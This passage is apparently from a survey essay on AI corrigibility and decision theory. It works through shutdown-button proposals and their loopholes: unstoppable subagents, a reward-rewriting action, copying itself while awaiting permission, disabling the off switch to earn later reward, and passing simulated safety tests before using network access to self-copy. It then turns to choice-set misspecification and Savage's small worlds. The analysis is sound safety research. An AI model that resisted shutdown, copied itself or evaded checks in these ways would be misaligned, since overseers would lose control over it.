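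Even when the three conditions hold, the agent may have other reasons to interfere with the button. If disabling it would raise car production, the agent would disable it, which breaks the second requirement. Holtman proposes building the hardware so that tampering always uses up resources the agent could have spent on cars. That works only for the ways of tampering that the builders have thought of.

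Holtman's theorem would still hold if the agent built a subagent that makes only engines, but it would not ensure that anyone could stop that subagent. The post-button goal counts finished cars, so an unstoppable engine line incurs no penalty. Holtman expects that a capable agent would usually want subagents it can redirect, in case its plans change. This is a plausible prediction about what the agent will find useful, but the proof does not establish it. He also suggests penalising the agent for any subagent that cannot be stopped, though he admits that "subagent" and "stopped" are hard to define without loopholes.

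### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi takes a more direct approach and rewards the assistant for deferring. In the one-round version, the assistant has the three moves of the off-switch game and can also send the human a message. Its score is a weighted sum of five terms. The example weights below meet the theorem's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any breach of the caution term loses a full point.

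| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | 0 if a chosen set of side measures is undisturbed, −1 otherwise | 3 |
| Task | between −1 and 1 | 1 |

Waiting scores at worst 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, when the assistant lies, disturbs the side measures and does as badly as possible on the task. Either of the other moves scores at best −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the assistant always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and avoids side effects. The task score affects only its choice among the remaining actions.

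This argument assumes nothing about the human's judgement or knowledge, so it avoids two of the main problems with the off-switch theorem. But deference then has little to do with the human's interests. Nayebi gives an example in which the assistant is perfectly corrigible but does harm, because the human approves every proposal. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's assumption that the human refuses proposals that are worse than shutting down.

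In the theorem's setting, a fourth move also can't beat waiting, as long as its task value stays within the range used to set the weights. Nayebi's definition gives a deference score of 0 to anything other than the three listed moves, so a new move could score at most 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. Waiting with an honest and harmless message scores at least 7 + 4 − 1 = 10.

An action that changes the scoring itself would not stay within that range. Nayebi includes such an action, called REWIRE, in a separate theorem showing that maximising an ordinary single reward cannot meet all five requirements in general. REWIRE replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any real one. The three-move game has no such action. If a version with several rounds did, the assistant could break every rule in one round and lose at most 32 points, the gap between the best possible total (12) and the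 worst (−20). A large enough rewritten reward would outweigh that loss, even if the assistant cared little about later rounds.

In a revised version published in 2026, Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the problem with single rewards, and adds a side measure that detects any change to the assistant's values. Neither is enough here, because the gaps stop the task from outweighing the safety terms but REWIRE replaces the whole total, and the new side measure can subtract at most three points from the assistant's score. A better reply is that an agent that judges a rewritten future by its present values, as Holtman's does, would see no gain in REWIRE. Nayebi also suggests hard-wiring the values, which would be an incapacity guarantee and would fail if the assistant or anyone else found a way to change them.

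Other options would leave the theorem true but insufficient. Suppose the assistant asks for permission and copies itself to another computer while it waits. If the scoring treats this as waiting, the assistant gets the full score for deference. The switch still works on the original, and the assistant has told the human nothing false. Only the caution term can penalize the copying, and only if one of the side measures registers it.

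Nayebi expects a varied set of side measures to catch such cases. The revised version compares each measure with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing, and Nayebi argues that this also blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. The proofs do not specify which side measures to use, so instead of listing every harmful action, the designer has to list everything that such an action might disturb.

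Soares and colleagues had already warned against relying on penalties, arguing that an agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would respond to a penalty for deception by looking for exotic methods that the definition of deception did not cover. Nayebi's weights work well against violations that the scoring detects, because no task reward can make up for such a violation, but they do nothing about violations that the scoring misses.

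### More rounds and more actions

In the version with many rounds, the designer can supply any finite list of commands, as long as the task and caution terms give each one a score. One of these commands starts a new agent. Nayebi defines it so that every agent it starts inherits the same five terms, which is how the proof meets the fourth requirement. No command on the list starts an agent that ignores the button. But if the assistant can write and run ordinary programs, it can also start a new agent that way, and that agent need not inherit the terms.

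Nayebi also allows for an assistant that has learned its five terms imperfectly. In a single round, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or disturbs a side measure is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where C depends on the weights and is 7/3 for those in the table. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12%. The scoring error here is the largest error in any possible situation. An action that was missing from the training data could have a score that is wrong by far more than 0.01, and the 12% figure would then mean nothing.

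With many rounds, the deference points themselves can give the assistant a reason to stay on. Suppose it earns 11 points for each round of honest waiting, the task is worth nothing either way, and an assistant that has been switched off earns no points. If the human is about to switch it off and it disables the switch without permission, it scores −7 − 5 + 4 − 3 = −11 in that round, 22 points less than if it had waited. But it can then earn 11 points in each later round. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, three more rounds are worth 11 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 26.8 points, which is more than the 22 it lost by disabling the switch.

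Nayebi's theorem rules this out by requiring the assistant to give the future very little weight. If γ is the weight of the next round relative to the current one, Nayebi's proof puts the limit on γ at 1/3 or lower, unless the designer caps the rewards. The theorem's conditions appear to be stricter. They require the caution weight to be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the largest task value. The other three safety weights must each exceed the caution weight, and one of them, the deference weight, must be more than 1.5 times as large, so M is more than 4.5 times the caution weight. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/10. An assistant that plans a day's work could hardly discount the future that steeply.

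In a blog post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi replies to a similar worry by arguing that the four safety terms each test a single step and only the task term covers future steps. An assistant built that way would not consider future deference points, so it would have no reason to save them up. But the objective in the theorem adds up all five terms over all rounds. The commenter who raised the worry agreed that the formalism worked, but said the challenge was to get a real AI to be suitably short-sighted about the safety terms.

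### Checking an agent that someone has hacked

Hard-wired values offer no protection once an attacker has overwritten them. Nayebi therefore asks whether anyone could check that a hacked agent is still corrigible, and proves that no procedure can do this for every agent and environment. For any computer program, one can build an agent that stays idle while the program runs and misbehaves if it ever finishes. A checker that was always right about such agents would solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program eventually finishes, which no algorithm can do.

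Nayebi calls this a simple argument that may already be folklore. It does not show that every agent is impossible to check. For example, the can-collecting robot is easy to check completely because it has only two battery levels and three actions.

The problem becomes manageable if the checker looks only at a fixed number of steps. It can run the agent many times in simulation and estimate how often the agent breaks the rules. Nayebi shows that this takes a reasonable amount of computing time and can keep the developer's model and its users' data private.

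The proof's test for safety is weaker than its definition of safety. By definition, a safe agent has no chance of breaking the rules within the fixed number of steps. The test passes an agent if its estimated rate of rule-breaking is below one in four, so an agent that breaks the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. A lower threshold and more runs would help, but sampling alone cannot show that the chance is exactly zero.

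More runs would not test options that the simulation leaves out. An agent that can reach a network in deployment but not in the simulation could pass every run and then use the network to copy itself.

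## What if the model is wrong about the human's options?

Models of oversight list what the human can do as well as what the agent can do, and the list of human actions can also be wrong. In the off-switch game, Alice can press the switch or leave it alone, and Rob treats either response as evidence of what she wants. If she can't reach the switch, Rob will mistake her inaction for a choice to leave it alone.

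A robot that learns from people's choices has to compare what they did with what they could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of human feedback this way, including demonstrations, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. In each case the human picks from a set of options, called her choice set. They model her as noisily rational, which means that she usually picks the best option and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. If C is her choice set and r(c) is the value of option c to her, the probability that she picks c is

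P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), where the sum covers every option c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliable she is. When β is 0, she picks at random, and as β grows, she approaches perfect rationality. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible r, multiplies it by this expression, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The options she turned down appear only in the sum in the denominator, so a mistake about her choice set affects the result through that sum. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot often has to guess this set and may get it wrong.

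*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this mistake. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging, without noticing that the supermarket also sells a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose β is 2 and the robot initially thinks it equally likely that he prefers the flashy pack by one point or the dull pack by one point. If he saw both packs, he would buy the flashy one with probability 88% in the first case and 12% in the second. So when he buys it, the robot, assuming he saw both, becomes 88% sure that he likes flashy packaging. But if he saw only the flashy pack, he would buy it in either case, so the robot should have stayed at 50%.

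### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by comparing the robot's list of human options with the real list, and by whether the best option on either list was available to the human. They set aside cases where the human picks something that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot would then see a choice its model rules out and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

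| Class | Robot's list | Could the human pick the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she lacks | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

(There is no B1, because a list that only leaves things out can't contain an option she lacks.)

The losses come from simulations in which a robot crosses a 20 × 20 grid with lava on some squares. The true reward depends on how much lava it touches, whether it reaches the goal, and how many steps it takes. The robot is given the weight for reaching the goal but has to learn the other two from a simulated human, who demonstrates the best path among her options. Freedman and colleagues calculated what the robot would infer from the demonstration with the correct list of her options and with the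 wrong one, then had it plan a path from each inference. The loss is the difference in true reward between the two paths. For each class, they ran six random pairs of lists in each of four grids, for a total of 24 runs.

The median loss was zero in every class, so a wrong list often did not change the robot's plan enough to matter. Leaving out real options (A1) tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding false ones (A2) made it underconfident by the same amount, because swapping the two lists turns an A1 error into an A2 error. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is exactly zero if every pair of lists is as likely as its swap and the human would make the same choice from either list. A loss can be negative because a wrong list sometimes moves the robot closer to the truth by luck.

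The largest loss in class B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2. That run accounts for half of the B3 average, so the experiment is better evidence that B3 errors can be disastrous than of the size of a typical loss.

Random lists are not very realistic, so Freedman and colleagues tried a plausible human bias in a fifth grid. The human takes "goal" to mean the end of the journey, so she considers only paths that end at the goal. The robot assumes she also considered a path that avoids the lava and ends elsewhere. She demonstrates a long path that crosses some lava, and the robot loses 0.666 because it wrongly assumes she considered that one other path.

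### Learning the opposite of the truth

In the extreme B3 case, the human can demonstrate only two paths, both bad. She picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options contains that path but not the worse one, and its other entries are shorter paths with less lava. As far as the robot can tell, she has picked the longest path with the most lava. It concludes that she likes lava and long journeys, when she dislikes both.

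With a B2 list, the robot would also know about the worse path she rejected. In a matched example, it correctly learned that she dislikes lava, although it still concluded that she likes long journeys. A B2 list gives this protection only if the human has more than one option, as Freedman and colleagues point out, and a person who can't reach the off switch has only one.

### A switch out of reach

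In the earlier hotel example, Rob thinks the hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice. He proposes it and will book it unless she presses the switch. Rob doesn't know that the switch is in a locked room. Alice does nothing because she can't reach it.

Rob assumes that Alice is rational and could have pressed the switch, so it takes her silence to mean that the hotel is worth at least zero. It therefore raises its estimate from 10 to 30. But she would have been silent whatever the hotel was worth, so the right estimate is still 10.

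| | What Rob believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the booking goes ahead | 60% | 100% |
| Value of the hotel, given her silence | 30 | 10 |
| Value of deferring | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10 |
| Value of booking at once | 10 | 10 |

Rob still defers, as the off-switch theorem predicts, but Alice does not benefit. If Rob had another option that was certain to be worth 14, it would still defer, and lose 4 points on average. The false estimate would also lead Rob to choose this hotel next time over one known to be worth 20, and lose 10 points on average. If Alice hates the hotel, more evidence will not correct the estimate, because Rob has already given that possibility zero probability and Bayes' rule cannot raise it.

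With a noisily rational model, Rob avoids such certainty but makes nearly the same mistake. When β is 0.2, one silence raises Rob's estimate to 29.3. If Rob proposes the same hotel ten times and counts each silence as a separate choice, the estimate reaches about 36.6.

This differs from Neth's case, in which Rob knows how often Alice's answers mislead and allows for it. It also differs from the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues, where the human lacks information but can act on what she knows. Here, Alice may know exactly what the hotel is worth to her but be unable to act on that knowledge.

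Rob would do better with some doubt about whether Alice can reach the switch. If Rob assigned a 10% chance that she couldn't, its estimate after a silence would be 26.9, and it would give up as much as 0.8 points to have the switch moved within her reach. If Rob were certain that she could reach the switch, it wouldn't give up any points to have it moved.

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues write that when a person has only one option, her choice "reveals nothing about her preferences". Their method therefore needs a guarantee that everyone has at least two options, or a known limit on how often people have only one. They applied it to car insurance and found that the decisions of more than three in four households made sense only if those households were choosing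 from a limited set of deductibles. In one market studied in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), allowing for unseen choice sets cut the top brand's estimated share from 29% to 10% and moved it to fourth place.

A false option like Alice's switch is harder to notice than a missing one. If Rob doesn't know that Alice can phone the hotel and cancel, it will find out the first time she does. But an unpressed switch looks the same whether or not Alice can reach it. Rob would have to check, for example by asking her to press the switch when nothing is at stake.

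### Other reasons for silence

Robotics researchers often treat a person's silence as information. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, for example, count both intervention and non-intervention as feedback. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into holes, and to push the arm whenever it needed correcting. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from a bad robot, which would have failed three times out of four without help, although the researchers had expected them to miss more errors when the robot was good at the task. All of these people could reach the arm, so silence can mislead a robot even when it has the right list of the person's options.

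*MILE* (2025) offers a way to account for some of this. In its model, the human intervenes only if her preferred action is considerably better than what she expects the robot to do, and the threshold depends on the effort of intervening. In a version without noise, if the effort of pressing the switch counts as a loss of 10 points for Alice, her silence shows only that the hotel is worth at least −10, so Rob's estimate rises to 25 instead of 30. If the effort counts as a loss of 40 points or more, Rob learns nothing from her silence, just as when the switch is out of reach.

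Another approach is to rely less on interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. When an existing method trained the lander only to avoid being stopped, it learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Their own method also penalises departures from the robot's earlier behaviour, and the lander trained with it did land. If nobody could reach the stop button, only this second penalty would remain, and the robot would carry on as before, which for Rob would be like keeping its estimate at 10.

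Researchers disagree about which way to err when the human's options are uncertain. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. The benefit they found in A2 was tiny compared with the variation between runs, so their case rests mainly on avoiding B3. *I Know What You Meant* recommends the opposite, and proves that underestimating the human's options has a better worst case than overestimating them.

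In the hotel example, wrongly leaving an action out of the model of Alice risks a smaller loss than wrongly including one. Suppose Alice stays silent and Rob must then choose between this hotel and one certain to be worth 20. If Rob wrongly assumes that Alice could have pressed the switch, it picks the uncertain hotel and could lose up to 60 points compared with the certain one. If it wrongly assumes that she couldn't, it picks the certain hotel and misses out on at most 40 points. The average loss is 10 in both cases.

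A better model of the human should help, but a nearly correct one is not guaranteed to be good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the learned reward. In the paper's experiments, however, the reward error consistently fell as the model improved.

### When the robot ignores a real order

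Rob's mistake leaves it willing to defer, but other mistakes stop a robot from deferring at all. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a series of small games. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which a robot learns a person's goal while working with her. In the first game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to score the −50 outcome as +54.

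The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human says. In 5% of games this loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. The best possible average is then −1.05. Adding a shutdown command worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown command, which is an incapacity guarantee. The human can now order the safe action every time, and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But the guarantee fails once the robot has one extra action, a route that avoids the point where she can shut it down. The faulty robot takes that route because it accounts for people occasionally giving the wrong order, and the average is negative again.

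Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, even a robot without the error shuts itself down, and the game is worth nothing. If the reward matches what the robot expects from carrying on, as in utility indifference, the outcome depends on whether the detour leaves the robot slightly worse or slightly better off.

These games show that an error in the robot's goal can remove its reason to defer, but not how often this would happen. The totals also depend on the numbers chosen. If the risky action could lose only 28 points instead of 50, the first game's average would be positive even without a shutdown command.

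### Is disobedience ever useful?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) had argued before Carey that perfect obedience has a drawback. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that learns the human's preferences from her orders and decides for itself. The two do equally well if she always gives the best order. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the second robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as a debate over whether this kind of learning is a feature or a bug.

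Milli and colleagues' proof assumes that the robot has a correct model, and they doubt that it will. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extras obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers recommend erring on the side of obedience until models improve. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period, checks whether the orders fit its model, and keeps obeying if they don't.

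Carey replies that a robot can pass this test with a badly wrong model. Suppose it treats a good action and a bad one as a single action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial, and afterwards takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down again.

Hard-coding only the shutdown command would keep most of the benefit that Milli and colleagues describe, since the robot could still use its own judgement about every other order. Carey wants a small, verified module to make the robot obey that command. It should work even if the designers got the robot's reward, prior beliefs or list of actions wrong, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it.

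Such a module would deal with Carey's faulty robot, which ignores a real order because its goal is wrong. A test in which somebody gives the order would also expose that robot. Rob has the right goal and would pass the same test, because the tester would be able to reach the switch. The module would not help Alice either, because it acts on shutdown commands and she cannot send one.

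## When can a small decision problem stand in for a larger one?

Every proof discussed so far replaces a complicated situation with a short table of actions, possible facts and results. Decision theorists have argued since the 1950s about when such a table is good enough, usually with human choices in mind. Much of the argument goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, proves that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility, with probabilities that express the person's own beliefs. This result is the core of Bayesian decision theory.

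In Savage's theory, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his best-known example, someone is making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. Suppose that it has a 20% chance of being rotten, that each egg in the omelette is worth one point, and that washing a saucer costs half a point:

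| Act | Egg is good (80%) | Egg is rotten (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette: 6 | No omelette: 0 | 4.8 |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 5.5 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 5 | Five-egg omelette: 5 | 5 |

The cook should use the saucer.

### Looking before you leap

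Savage calls a simplified problem like this a small world, and the fully detailed problem behind it the grand world. A small world ignores some distinctions between states, so each of its states corresponds to many grand-world states. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" completely describes a world that consists of one brown egg. But if the world is the box of twelve that the egg came from, the same description leaves 2,048 possible states, because each of the other eleven eggs could be good or rotten.

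Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. If this is taken to the limit, a person makes only one decision, which is how to live. Savage associated this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap", but he thought it "utterly ridiculous" to follow the proverb that far, because nobody could think through every possible plan for a whole life, or even for a picnic. He took the opposing proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", to mean isolating a problem small enough that "Look before you leap" can be applied to it. He could not give rules for choosing these small problems, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

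Reducing a larger decision problem to a small one can make uncertain prospects look like certain results. Savage imagines that Jones can buy a saloon car, buy a convertible, or keep his money. In the simplest analysis, each choice leads to a definite enjoyment. But the convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if illness in the family leaves him short of money. A consequence in the small problem (the "small world") is therefore an act with uncertain results in the larger one (the "grand world").

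### Splitting states

The philosopher James Joyce set a standard for these simplifications in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Someone who picks an act in a small world should be committed to the view that she would still pick it in the grand world. She can't check this by solving the grand-world problem she was trying to avoid, but she can calculate expected utility in a way that gives the same answer however finely she divides up the possibilities. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) calls this property partition invariance and argues that a theory without it can't be applied to real-life decisions.

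The formula he recommends comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If the cases E cover every possibility and no two of them overlap, then

value of A = Σ P(E | A) × value of (A and E).

The value of a coarse outcome is the average of its finer cases, weighted by their probabilities. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, uses an example from Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, in which the cook has a guest who can taste whether eggs are fresh. Suppose that the eggs are as likely to be fresh as stale, and that freshness adds a point to an omelette and staleness takes one away:

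| Act | Good, fresh (40%) | Good, stale (40%) | Rotten, others fresh (10%) | Rotten, others stale (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Saucer | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Throw away | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

There are twice as many states, but the last column is the same as before. The cook could also split the states by the weather or the price of butter, and the saucer would still rank first as long as the finer values average to the old ones.

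That condition matters because partition invariance does not make the original numbers right. Suppose the sixth egg comes from a different farm, where 1% of the eggs that look and smell good cause food poisoning, and that food poisoning has a value of −100. A six-egg omelette is then worth 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 100 = 4.94, not the 6 the cook assigned it. The value of breaking the egg into a saucer drops to about 4.5, and throwing the egg away becomes the best option. Savage distinguished between merging states and ignoring some of them. He thought ignoring states might be useful when the person regards them as virtually impossible, but a cook who has never heard of food poisoning has not judged it virtually impossible.

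Savage's own formula is not partition invariant. It uses the same probability for a state whichever act the person chooses:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A(S)).

This works in the first table because breaking an egg doesn't affect whether it was rotten. Suppose the cook instead sorts the possibilities by whether the family gets an omelette and, before choosing, gives the omelette a 90% chance. Savage's formula then gives the bowl a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, more than the saucer's 5.3. Jeffrey's formula uses the 80% chance of an omelette given that the egg goes into the bowl, and gives the correct value of 4.8. Joyce says that Savage's formula is sure to be right only in the grand world, where the act and the state together settle everything the person cares about.

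Savage found that a small world can also give a false picture of someone's beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks that next summer is as likely to be dry as wet. A convertible would be worth 30 to her in a dry summer and 10 in a wet one. A ticket that wins the car only if the summer is dry is therefore worth 15 to her, and one that wins it only if the summer is wet is worth 5. Anyone who assumes the car is worth the same to her in either summer will conclude from her choices that she thinks a dry summer is 75% likely. Savage used the term "pseudo-microcosm" for a small world that passes all his consistency tests but gives the wrong probabilities. He thought people were unlikely to be fooled by one, but he had no practical test for it and called this "ground for caution".

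### Agents that dislike risk

Some theories of rational choice lack partition invariance entirely. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is meant to allow people to care more about avoiding bad outcomes than expected utility theory permits. It values a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. In her main example, the function squares that chance.

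In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) apply this to a gamble that pays 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. It is worth 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. Lumping the two lower outcomes together replaces them with a single outcome worth (1/2)² = 1/4, the value of an even chance of 0 or 1. The gamble is then worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Only the level of detail has changed, and ordinary expected utility is 1 either way.

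The level of detail can also reverse a choice. Most people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. This preference is half of the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that expected utility theory can't explain. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 1 and 2, Buchak's theory also ranks the certain million higher, at 1 against 0.9901 for the gamble. But someone who receives $1 million may still have a good or bad life. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a narrow bell curve of ways that life could turn out, the theory ranked the gamble higher, at 0.900 against 0.887 for the million.

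One reply, attributed to Edward McClennen, is that people may choose how far ahead to look and treat the outcomes at that point as final. That would preserve the usual preference, but two people with the same beliefs and tastes could then make opposite choices because one looked further ahead.

### Splitting acts

Savage noticed that his table was incomplete in another way. If a rotten egg ruins the omelette, the cook still has to decide what to do about breakfast. So "break it into the bowl" is really several acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if it is rotten, or breaking it into the bowl and taking the family to a restaurant if it is rotten. Suppose toast is worth 2 and the restaurant 4:

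| Version of "break it into the bowl" | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| If the egg is rotten, go without breakfast | 4.8 |
| If the egg is rotten, have toast | 5.2 |
| If the egg is rotten, go to a restaurant | 5.6 |

Breaking the egg into the bowl is worth 5.6, because the cook can choose the restaurant, and that beats the saucer's 5.3. Averaging the three would give 5.2 and make the saucer look better. Savage applies the same rule to lottery prizes. He suggests valuing a cash prize by the best of the many purchases the winner could make with it.

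The cook can choose an act but not a state, such as whether the eggs are fresh. The best version is the right measure only if the person making the decision also picks the version. If the cook's children pick at random, the bowl is worth 5.2. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (Piermont and Pivato, 2024) models people who judge a vague description by the worst thing it could mean. Such a person would value the bowl at 4.8.

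Jeffrey's formula averages over versions of an act, weighting each by the cook's belief that it will follow. His framework allows this because it treats a person's own acts as propositions with probabilities. If the cook is sure to choose the restaurant, the average is 5.6, the same as the value of the best version. If the cook might panic and serve toast, the average is lower. So partition invariance holds for acts too, but only if the cook correctly predicts their own later choices, whereas splitting the states required only correct beliefs about eggs.

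### Adding an act

Now suppose there is a glass of water on the table. A rotten egg floats and a good one sinks, so the cook can test the egg without dirtying a saucer. If the test never fails, the family gets a six-egg omelette when the egg is good and a five-egg omelette when it is rotten, which is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8. This is more than any other action is worth, although the states and their probabilities are the same as in the first table. Had the cook divided the states more finely without adding the water test to the list of actions, the saucer would still have ranked above the bowl and the bin, and the cook would not have found the better option.

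*Decision Flexibility* (2013) illustrates this with a clairvoyant who can truthfully answer any clear question of fact. In its example, someone betting on coin flips could ask the clairvoyant how the next coin will land, but couldn't find out whether to bet on horses instead. Similarly, the clairvoyant could tell the cook whether the egg is rotten but wouldn't mention the glass of water.

One might reply that Savage's theory already includes every act, because his proof assumes that the person has preferences over all functions from states to consequences. *Great Expectations. Part I* calls this "a rather strong assumption". The omelette table has two states and six consequences, so there are 36 such functions. Drechsler therefore argues that a detailed enough list of states and consequences makes the list of acts complete.

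That is true of the acts the cook can describe. The water test is one of the 36, since both its consequences are already in the table. But only three of the 36 were on the cook's list of options. Nine are worth more than the saucer, including one that produces a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. Another wastes a good sixth egg when that egg is rotten, which is impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects to making people rank acts they believe are impossible, and prefers Jeffrey's framework partly because it doesn't require this. A complete ranking of imaginable acts doesn't show the cook which of them are available.

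### Does Bayesian theory fail in large worlds?

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that economists have forgotten Savage's restriction and treat Bayesian theory as the only rational way to make any decision. His argument depends on where a person's probabilities come from. In his reading of Savage, she first asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events. These snap judgements will probably contradict one another, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. Only then can a single set of starting probabilities summarise them, and her only use for Bayes' rule is to recover the judgements without having to remember them all.

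In a large world, a decision-maker can't consider every course of events in advance. Sooner or later something happens that she had not considered, and Binmore thinks it may then be rational for her to change her mind about old questions in ways that Bayes' rule does not allow. He says nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

Savage called it ridiculous to plan a whole life in every detail, and he proposed breaking large problems into small ones. Binmore cites him as making a broader claim, that it would be ridiculous to apply the theory outside a small world. This discrepancy only slightly weakens Binmore's argument, because Savage admitted that he had no general rule for choosing the small problems.

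Most defences of small-world reasoning concede a good deal to Binmore. Drechsler holds that Bayesian principles are correct within a small world but may be too restrictive where a person can't list the states or predict what an act will lead to. Shafer treats an expected utility calculation as an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance. The strength of the analogy can vary from case to case. Binmore does not object to using Bayesian theory as a modelling tool, or to starting with probabilities that have worked well in similar problems. The dispute is mainly about whether the theory is a universal standard of rationality.

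*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) disagrees with Savage more directly. On Savage's view, making more considerations explicit should never change the choice, because a good small world already takes them into account implicitly. *Defeasible Decisions* treats such changes as "a fact of life" and recommends enlarging the model as deliberation goes on. A standard objection is that someone who revises her choices this way could make two commitments that together guarantee a loss. The reply is that nobody who had already made the first commitment would make the second.

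Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition, since its rules list every move, while Savage says that chess is too big for anyone to plan a whole game in advance. They can both be right if "small" can mean either that the list of options is complete or that the person can work through it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) takes the second approach and compares a problem's complexity with the person's mental capacity. It finds that in big worlds, someone with limited memory can sometimes do best by ignoring some states, which is never the best policy in small ones. This is a good defence of leaving things out on purpose, but it doesn't help a cook who has never thought of the water test.

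### When unconsidered choices don't matter

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a person with limited awareness can trust her small world, in the sense that her best choice in it is still part of her best overall plan once she is aware of everything. Unlike most of the work above, their model covers both facts and decisions of her own that she hasn't thought of.

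Two conditions are enough. The first is that the things she has considered and the things she hasn't must make separate contributions to her utility. If *r* is the contribution of the first and *v* of the second, her total utility has to take the form

*r* + *v* + *k* × *r* × *v*,

where *k* is a constant that keeps both 1 + *kr* and 1 + *kv* positive. The second is that the facts she has considered must be statistically independent of those she hasn't. Writing R and V for the expected values of *r* and *v*, her expected utility is then

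R + V + *k*RV = R × (1 + *k*V) + V.

Since 1 + *k*V is positive, raising R helps whatever the value of V. She can therefore choose the best of the options she knows about and leave the rest for later. When *k* is zero, the first condition is sufficient by itself.

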